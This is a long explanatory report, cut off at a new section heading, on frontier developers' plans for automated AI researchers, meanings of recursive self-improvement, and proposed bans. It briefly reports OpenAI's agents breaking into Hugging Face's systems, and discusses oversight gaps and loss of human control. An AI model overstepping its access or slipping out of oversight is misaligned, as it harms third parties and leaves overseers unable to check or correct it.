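# AI developers' plans for automated AI researchers and proposals to ban AI that improves AI

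## What is an automated AI researcher, and what is a ban on AI that improves AI?

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do AI research on its own. Given a goal, such as making a model cheaper to train, it would choose the experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, intends to have one by March 2028, and other large developers are working toward similar systems. A ban on AI that improves AI would forbid such work, entirely or past a stated limit. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have proposed versions. Both the plans and the proposed bans concern particular parts of AI research.

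### The work of building a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and the companies that train such models are called frontier developers. The central step in building one is the training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, sometimes for three months or more. Most of the human labour goes into the work around this run. AI research and development (AI R and D) includes both the run and that work.

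*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most detailed public breakdown of AI R&D. It groups more than sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has since used the same phases to sort the work its researchers hand over to AI.

Deciding means settling what to work on and where the computing power goes. A typical task is choosing whether to scale up a "post-training recipe" (a way of training a model further after its first long pass over text) that has worked on a small model. Designing means turning an idea into a workable plan, such as a specification for an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Building means writing the code for that experiment and assembling its dataset. Running means starting the job, watching it and fixing it when it fails. *When AI builds itself*, a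 June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and somebody had to find the one obscure debugging flag responsible. Analysing means finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark (a standard test). Communicating means writing the memo that tells colleagues what the experiment found, and the next round of deciding starts from those findings.

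These phases take very different amounts of time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI said that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. A company could therefore automate most of its researchers' hours by automating the building and running phases, while people still made nearly every decision about direction. The list's makers acknowledge that they based it on how humans work, and that AI systems might make progress in very different ways, perhaps without writing memos.

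### Four degrees of automation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. This scale suits single tasks, but a coarser one that describes how people and AI work together overall is more useful for comparing a company's plans with a proposed law.

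| Degree | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant | Helps with single steps, such as drafting a function or explaining an error | Everything else, including fitting the pieces together |
| 2. Intern | Completes assigned, well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days | Choose and specify the tasks, step in when needed, check the results |
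| 3. Researcher | Runs whole projects, including the choice of experiments | Set the goals, supervise, decide what goes into the next model |
| 4. Closed loop | Designs, trains and tests its own successor, which then does the same | Nothing that the process depends on |

"Intern" is OpenAI's term, but Anthropic makes a similar distinction by describing how its employees' assignments change as they gain experience. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and devises the method. The most senior employees ask what the team should build next quarter. An intern system can do tasks much harder than fixing a button, provided somebody has specified them. A researcher system takes an open-ended goal and runs as many experiments as it needs to pursue it. People still decide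 what to build next until the loop closes.

A single company can be at several degrees of automation at once, with agents (AI systems that act through software tools over many steps) watching training runs unaided while people make every choice about what to train. The line between an automated researcher and a closed loop is also blurry. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, considered a process in which the AI does all the work and humans only supply more hardware or approve each step. He compared those humans to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asked whether the judge would ever overrule it. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, engineers may find it even harder to push back against a superhuman one. "Under human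 supervision" can therefore describe a laboratory where people direct the work closely or one where they approve work they no longer follow.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. The word "self" is misleading because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the thing that improves may be a whole organisation of people, agents, automated tests and data centres, and no single program has to rewrite its own code. RSI does require the gains from one cycle to add to the capacity for the next, which a rising share of AI-written code doesn't establish by itself.

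People use the term for anything from the assistant to the closed loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it broadly, as AI facilitating its own research and development, with the resulting systems facilitating it further. A coding assistant can qualify under that definition. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to signs at Anthropic that AI was contributing to faster AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added that this had not yet happened. Scientific American, reporting on Anthropic's essay, described systems that build their successors "with little human input", a looser definition that could include the researcher degree.

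OpenAI uses the term differently again. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports on the company's "progress toward RSI" and reserves "full RSI" for the end point. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the post never spelled out the abbreviation, and guessed that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence), another goal whose meaning has always depended on who is using the term.

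Experts also have trouble agreeing on what RSI means. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, and its members soon realised they needed to define the term more clearly. Conitzer observed that if RSI includes a process that AI greatly speeds up while humans still do some of the steps, it already seems to be happening.

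*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use "self-improvement" both for a model that rereads its draft to fix a mistake and for an agent that rewrites its own codebase. The survey distinguishes systems mainly by who or what defines "better". In *bounded self-refinement*, a system improves against a fixed outside check, such as a suite of software tests or a proof checker. In *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the check. Nearly all the surveyed papers belong to the bounded kind, mostly with humans auditing the outcome. This is somewhat reassuring about published research, but less so about frontier developers, because outsiders can see only as much of their internal work as they publish.

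Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has more than one meaning, so one person can say that it has begun and another that it may never happen, and both can be right. The ambiguity matters more when someone proposes banning RSI, because the ban might cover either a closed loop that nobody has built or the coding tools that developers use every day.

### Good's "intelligence explosion"

The idea is much older than the technology. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked on German naval codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1959) wrote that if somebody designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, added that people would teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical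 design. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

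That reasoning gives the direction of change but not its speed. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the explosion would die out. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They describe a loop in which better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI. Whether the loop accelerates after full automation depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. It compares the growth of this workforce with the growing difficulty of new advances. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if it is above 1, progress speeds up for as long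 as *r* stays there.

They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The second condition is a large assumption, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to that used in the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle the question, and Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

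Good's 1959 paper ends with the possibility of "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. By 1965, Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Today's fear is that people will lose oversight of a process that speeds itself up. As staff do less of the work, they lose chances to catch errors and the expertise to recognise them. A system with faulty goals could also pass those goals on to its successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Faster research tends to widen this gap because there is more to review and each decision matters more, but AI tools for checking AI work could narrow it.

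AI developers hope that automated researchers will speed up science. OpenAI expects them to make advanced AI cheaper for people worldwide. It also expects them to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions, since an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up as everything else accelerates.

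### Three kinds of prohibition

People who want to stop this process, or something close to it, have proposed different rules. A self-improvement ban would forbid AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems, or would allow it only up to a limit. A superintelligence ban would forbid AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, however it is made. A general pause would stop frontier development for a time, whatever the method. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

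Two hypothetical cases show how these rules differ. In the first, a company's engineers train a model without AI tools, and it outperforms people at nearly everything. A superintelligence ban would forbid this, but a self-improvement ban would permit it. In the second, AI agents at another company halve the cost of training a small, unremarkable model without making it more capable. A broad self-improvement ban would forbid this, but a superintelligence ban would permit it. A general pause would stop the first company but probably would not affect the second.

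Some proposed rules are milder than a full ban. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities may rise within a given period. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, described a rule under which the laboratory with the top-ranked model may not use that model for frontier AI research, though everyone else may. This works like a self-improvement ban on a single company. Howard doesn't want to slow RSI at all, but he argued that a leading laboratory that says it wants to slow RSI should accept this rule.

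Of the three prohibitions, the self-improvement ban conflicts most directly with the companies' announced plans. OpenAI says that it aims to build an automated AI researcher and that progress toward aligned RSI is important for its mission, but admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to the full version. Some of the proposed bans would outlaw that goal, and the broadest would also outlaw tools that OpenAI's researchers already use all day.

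## What has OpenAI promised to build, and by when?

OpenAI's early plans to automate research were about safety. In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research* proposed training AI systems to take over more and more of the company's alignment work. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike, to build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment work as a human expert. Sutskever and Leike doubted that people could reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so they planned to give this system a great deal of computing power and have it work on aligning its more capable successors. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and the company disbanded the team.

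Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed AI that speeds up AI research in two essays, neither of which gave a date for an automated researcher. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he predicted that AI systems would eventually become good enough to help make the next generation of systems. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he called the help that researchers already got from AI tools a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

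By autumn 2025, OpenAI had revived the automated researcher as a project for AI research as a whole. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, an interview that the investment firm a16z published on 25 September, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed a system that could come up with new ideas of real economic value. a16z described the system as OpenAI's "bigger bet". OpenAI gave dates for the project a month later.

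### The livestream of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, answered questions from the public. Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these two goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

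In his written recap on X, he stated the aim more firmly and was just as frank about the odds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him as describing a "true automated AI researcher" and saying that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". He announced it anyway because he thought its possible impact gave the public an interest in knowing. "Promise" is therefore a little strong for an internal target that OpenAI published with a warning that it might miss.

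Pachocki described the 2028 system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* reported. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the system would form hypotheses, run the experiments and write up the results with limited human supervision. The intern's job was smaller, but it still had to handle packages of work from end to end and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

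According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki expected mainly to keep scaling up deep learning, particularly the computing power a model uses while it reasons about a problem. A model that can usefully think for longer can take on longer pieces of research. He also pointed to work on leaving parts of a model's written reasoning uncorrected during training, to help people understand what the model is doing. The hope is that a model under less pressure to make its reasoning look good will record it more honestly.

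Altman said the effort would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. He also said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. That commitment covers all the company's infrastructure, including what it needs to serve ChatGPT users, and nobody has said how much of the capacity would go to the automated researcher.

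The announcement gave specific dates but described the product only vaguely. A day later, The Information asked how realistic the 2028 date was and noted that AI capable of improving itself had long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. One attraction is a possible lead over competitors. The Information reported in 2026 that many researchers believe the first laboratory to reach recursive self-improvement will pull so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. OpenAI had already written in November 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*, that safety research could inform a decision on whether "the whole field should slow development" as such systems came closer.

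### How OpenAI restated the goal in 2026

Pachocki gave a mixed account of progress in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. A year earlier he had typed all his own code, without autocomplete. The Decoder reported that AI could now finish in a weekend experiments that would once have taken him a week to code. But he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". In terms of Epoch AI's task list, he trusted the models to build and run experiments but kept much of the designing for himself. He repeated both target dates on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* in 2026, according to the blogger Chiang.

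In June 2026 OpenAI published two documents within a week that are hard to reconcile. The first, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June), proposed American legislation. It describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI", and reports "early signs" of it in current systems. By that broad definition, RSI had clearly begun. OpenAI expected RSI to intensify competition between developers and between nations, and said it could be the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade.

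The blueprint would have frontier developers do several things about it:

- assess their progress toward RSI as a severe risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons
- publish an account of how they track that progress
- give their measurements to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models
- let outside assessors, certified by CAISI, check the measurements periodically.

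CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether the safeguards were keeping up. The blueprint sets no level of self-improvement at which a developer would have to stop. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi took the "glass half full view" of the passage on RSI but complained that OpenAI was "not exactly leveling with you" about the size of the problem.

Six days later, the company put building an automated AI researcher first among its three main goals. It had just asked Congress to treat progress toward one as a severe risk. Altman and Pachocki (2026) defended the goal in *Built for broad benefit*, arguing that alignment is itself a hard research problem and that people will need AI working alongside them to solve it in time. The superalignment team made a similar argument in 2023, but its system was meant only for alignment, whereas the new one would also make models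 more capable.

They also softened the wording of the target. They wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". This wording doesn't require any single system to run a project by itself. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that deciding what is worth doing would remain a key role for people in the long term.

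### The intern, declared finished

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post on research acceleration that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the intern goal on schedule. It defined a "research intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) identifies three qualifiers in that sentence that narrow the claim. *Well-defined* means that someone has already turned a vague question into an assignment, which is often a good part of the difficulty in research. *Under human direction* means that a person may steer the system, and OpenAI's own figures show that people often did on the longer tasks. *A few days* is the scale of the work, whereas major research projects commonly take months.

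The definition also sets no minimum success rate for the intern. A system that finishes one three-day task in ten and a system that finishes nine in ten can both carry out "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Tejal Patwardhan, one of OpenAI's research leads, told the company's developer conference on 29 September that its models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. A reader could reasonably call a system with that success rate either an intern or an unreliable tool.

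OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for the intern. Pachocki reportedly wanted it to propose follow-on experiments reliably, and the September definition leaves this out. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one outlet's paraphrase of the livestream. That summer, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used a different standard, rating GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*. A comparison with actual interns would be more informative than a definition, provided that OpenAI published its method.

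OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. Gear Live thought the metrics were probably accurate but noted that nobody outside the company can check them. That seems right. There is no sign that OpenAI made anything up, and it acknowledges in its post that code and spending are poor measures of scientific progress. But a company that grades itself against its own definition is unlikely to fail by much, and people tend to drop the qualifiers when they repeat the result. Altman left them out at the September conference when he told 2,500 developers, "We now have an AI research intern."

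In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It wrote that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It had experienced this that summer, when it paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also said that rapid RSI is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision depends on whether people can keep control and on "informed democratic choices". On the day of the announcement, Pachocki published his own essay on the dangers and expressed hope for a slowdown.

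OpenAI again called for regulation, writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward RSI. In a separate policy post, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including shared measures of that progress. Such rules would partly fix the problem with the intern announcement, because an outside assessor would judge OpenAI's progress by shared measures, instead of the company judging itself by private ones. OpenAI says it will keep publishing voluntarily until Congress acts, as far as security and trade secrets allow.

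### From intern to researcher

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. To advance beyond the intern, a system would have to choose which hypotheses to test, notice when a line of work has failed, and keep a project coherent for far more than a few days. Pachocki was unwilling to hand over these tasks in March. They are also harder to measure than coding, since it may take months to discover that a research question was a bad choice.

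OpenAI has described the goal for March 2028 in noticeably different ways:

| Date of statement | What OpenAI expects | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" that delivers larger projects autonomously | Limited supervision |
| June 2026 | AI doing a "significant fraction" of the company's research | Work "in tandem" with the AI |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment | "Human supervision" |

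In the September wording, the intern works under human *direction* and the researcher under human *supervision*. Someone who directs a task has to decide what it is, but a supervisor may only need to watch and be able to step in, so the researcher could choose its own experiments. Supervision still keeps the stated goal short of full RSI, which OpenAI can't yet make safe, but the researcher would contribute to RSI by helping with "iterative improvements" to OpenAI's models.

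The post doesn't make clear how much supervision OpenAI intends. It sets no rule on how long agents may work between checks, how many results a person must read, or who can halt a project, so the nominal approval that Conitzer worried about would fit the description. OpenAI says its staff currently decide the research priorities, which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But this describes 2026, and OpenAI doesn't commit to keeping these decisions with its staff in 2028.

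OpenAI has kept its target date more consistent than its wording. It repeated March 2028 in June and again in September, when it reported "strong progress", and it does not appear to have moved the target since. *The jagged frontier*, a follow-up OpenAI published on 18 November, describes where its agents help with research and where they still do badly. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's message was that "humans are still central to AI development".

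Under the June wording, OpenAI could truthfully announce in March 2028 that it had met the goal if its scientists still designed most of the projects but handed a large share of the work to agents. Pachocki's original description would require a system to take a substantial project from hypothesis to written result on its own.

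## What have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers said they are building?

OpenAI appears to be the only large developer that has publicly set a target date for an automated AI researcher. Its competitors talk about the same kind of system, sometimes in more dramatic language, but most of their statements commit them to less. The developers' statements fall into four kinds: dated targets, forecasts, descriptions of present practice and reasons given to investors.

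A company that sets a dated target will look foolish if it misses the date, although OpenAI's intern goal showed that a company can make a target much easier to meet by also defining it. A forecast commits its author to much less, because it is about what will probably happen, possibly at another company, and the author doesn't have to make it happen. Anyone with access to a company's records could check its description of present practice. Reasons given to investors are harder to judge, because the company has an obvious motive to exaggerate but also a reason to be careful, since shareholders can sue over false statements in a share offering.

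Legislators considering a ban can use a company's stated targets to see what it would have to give up, and its descriptions of current practice to see what it would have to stop doing on the day the law took effect. A company's forecasts may not help them with either question.

### Anthropic and the date "20XX?"

Anthropic has not set a target. Its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, mainly describes practice. Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and the essay divides this work into stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. They then began pasting in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

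By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. In its essay, Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but does not commit to stopping short of it, offering only to slow down if competitors verifiably do the same.

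The essay sets out three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls as trends that now look exponential flatten out, perhaps because more data and computing power can't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic expects large changes even then, since most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models. It includes this future "for completeness" and thinks it unlikely, because nothing it can measure has levelled off so far.

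In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where AI development is heading. It imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and it worries that a government could use the same gains to watch its whole population. Progress would still be subject to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts hold everything back. Anthropic's staff already produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck.

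In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends almost entirely on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it. People would mostly oversee and check the work of a "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or stop if they couldn't. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could get worse with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic thinks more powerful AI might make clinical trials more productive, but could not speed up elections, friendships or the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects. Conitzer found this surprisingly modest for Anthropic.

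The second future Anthropic describes closely resembles OpenAI's stated target for March 2028. Anthropic presents it as a prediction, but is also doing the work that would make it come true.

One objection is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this is the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learned to pick good problems, it would let each researcher direct far more work. This is a persuasive argument that progress will speed up, but a less persuasive one that AI could improve itself without people, who would still need to choose the problems if it lacked that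 judgement. Anthropic admits it is unclear whether today's training methods can teach it.

### Forecasts from Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's leaders have been more willing than the company to talk about dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder, heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on the effects of powerful AI. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) gave a "60%+" chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and said he had reached this view reluctantly from public information. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported that he relied mainly on benchmark trends and gave a 30% chance by 2027. He told Axios that people would be able to say to such a system, "Make a better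 version of yourself", and it would go off and do it.

The following month Clark co-wrote the essay with "20XX?" in it. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind. A date in a company document can look like a plan, whereas a forecaster can be wrong without much consequence, particularly after giving odds of only 60%.

Some staff at frontier developers thought in early 2026 that AI could plausibly automate their jobs sooner, by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, gave a 10% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by then. No developer had announced full automation by early December.

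Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has talked mostly about "powerful AI", a broader idea than an automated AI researcher. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared it to a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further, and said he had taken the same view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gave a similar estimate for when one generation of AI could build the next by itself.

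Others have reported Amodei's timeline differently. Axios attributed to him a "strong belief" that this "country of geniuses" would be here within a year or two, while the summary of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, says "just a few years". If his estimate was one to two years in 2024 and is still one to two years in 2026, the estimated date is now two years later. The earlier estimate wasn't wrong, though, because "as little as" gives only the earliest date he considers plausible.

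Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave no dates but told TIME that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", a remark that Transformer repeated. His claim is hard to dispute if RSI is defined that broadly.

Anthropic made one commitment in May, promising in the Institute's research agenda to provide more detailed information about how much AI tools have sped up its own work, Axios reported. The agenda also included the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise to test the decisions of laboratory leaders, boards and governments. Axios described the agenda as partly a "positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility. Still, the promise is more useful to outsiders than another forecast would have been, because they can see whether Anthropic keeps it.

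### The same figures, shown to investors

By November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) discussed the company's evidence of its own acceleration alongside that plan. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) noted that some of Anthropic's charts came from its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to attract large investors before a listing. Anthropic had published similar measurements in June partly as a warning, but at a roadshow, evidence that a company is speeding up gives investors a reason to buy its shares.

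Conitzer doubts the view, held by some, that all the talk of self-improvement is marketing, since few companies would advertise a product by explaining how much damage it could do. That is a good reply about the warnings, but not about the claims of acceleration, which make Anthropic look valuable as well as dangerous. invertedpassion advised readers to remember the company's interest but still argued that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for the underlying records, but it doesn't show that the figures are false.

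Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described the goal much more bluntly than either company does. Conitzer recounts that Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

### Google DeepMind and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has said less about automating research than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its AlphaEvolve agent is one of the clearest working examples of AI that improves AI. AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to search for better algorithms.

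A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program and an automatic test that scores any version of it, for example by how fast it runs. Gemini proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version, and uses the most promising ones as the starting point for the next round. After many rounds the program may be much better than the original, even if nobody knew beforehand how to improve it.

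Kohli and Vahdat, in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, report that AlphaEvolve is making Google's infrastructure more efficient and that Google's cloud customers use it to improve their machine-learning models. Both are senior Google executives and their post is partly an advertisement, but someone with Google's records could check the claim about infrastructure. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training more efficient.

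AlphaEvolve is an example of what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, because people choose the problem and write the test. But when AlphaEvolve improves a program used to train Gemini, the next Gemini benefits, and AlphaEvolve can then use that model to propose better changes. Each step is ordinary engineering, but together the steps fit the broad definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anyone drafting a ban on self-improvement would have to decide whether software like this counts as a banned AI researcher or a permitted optimiser.

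Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, discussed a different kind of self-improvement at Davos in January 2026. He said in an interview that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. Axios called this recursive self-improvement, but a model can keep learning in this way without doing any AI research. Hassabis had worked on something similar with AlphaZero, a 2017 system that taught itself chess and Go, and he warned that the real world is "way messier" than a game. A program can easily check whether a chess move is legal, but checking whether a model learned a good lesson from millions of users is much harder.

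Hassabis has since sounded more excited but has given no more detail. He has described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own development. In August he told employees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "close at hand", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. He said this as he handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

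The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23* described Altman and Amodei as "intensely focused on coding and recursive self-improvement" and Hassabis as more interested in scientific discovery. Its author wondered whether this was why Google DeepMind seemed to be falling behind. That is only one commentator's impression, but it fits *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind research scientist that the company's DeepMind Institute published on 19 November. The essay treats recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up models and data, technological paradigm shifts, and better coordination among agents. It describes possibilities more than it predicts when they will happen. If it is right about the routes, a ban on self-improvement would close one directly and the others only so far as they depend on AI doing the research.

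The heads of Meta and xAI have said even less about what they are building. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has predicted superintelligence in the coming years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, went further in the summer of 2026 and said "We are in the Singularity," which he has argued since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Musk's remark is phrased as a description of the present, but it is too vague to check. In these statements, neither man says whether his company intends to automate its own research.

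### Start-ups that exist to close the loop

Several new companies have been much more direct about what they are building. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three other Google researchers: Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had most recently co-led the Gemini team. The Decoder reported that they plan to automate the research cycle from hypothesis and experiment to analysis, starting with large-scale machine-learning experiments and later extending to other sciences and engineering. The company will first use its system to improve its own AI architectures, according to Axios.

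Google still has ties to the people who left. Alphabet is among Discovery Loop's backers and will supply its cloud computing. The two companies also plan to work together on a research framework for machine-learning systems.

Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, makes self-improvement its whole business. "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher told Axios in January, adding that closing the loop correctly could automate the scientific method. GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm, co-led a $650 million funding round that valued the company at $4.65 billion. In its post *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV gives almost the same line as its reason for investing and says the company is building a system that "teaches AI to improve its own codebase". The company describes its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and Conitzer singled out the word "safe" for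 scrutiny. He also lists Ricursive Intelligence (the spelling is correct) and Mirendil among the start-ups working in this area.

People also move from the smaller companies to the large ones. Axios reported that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

### A Chinese roadmap with five levels

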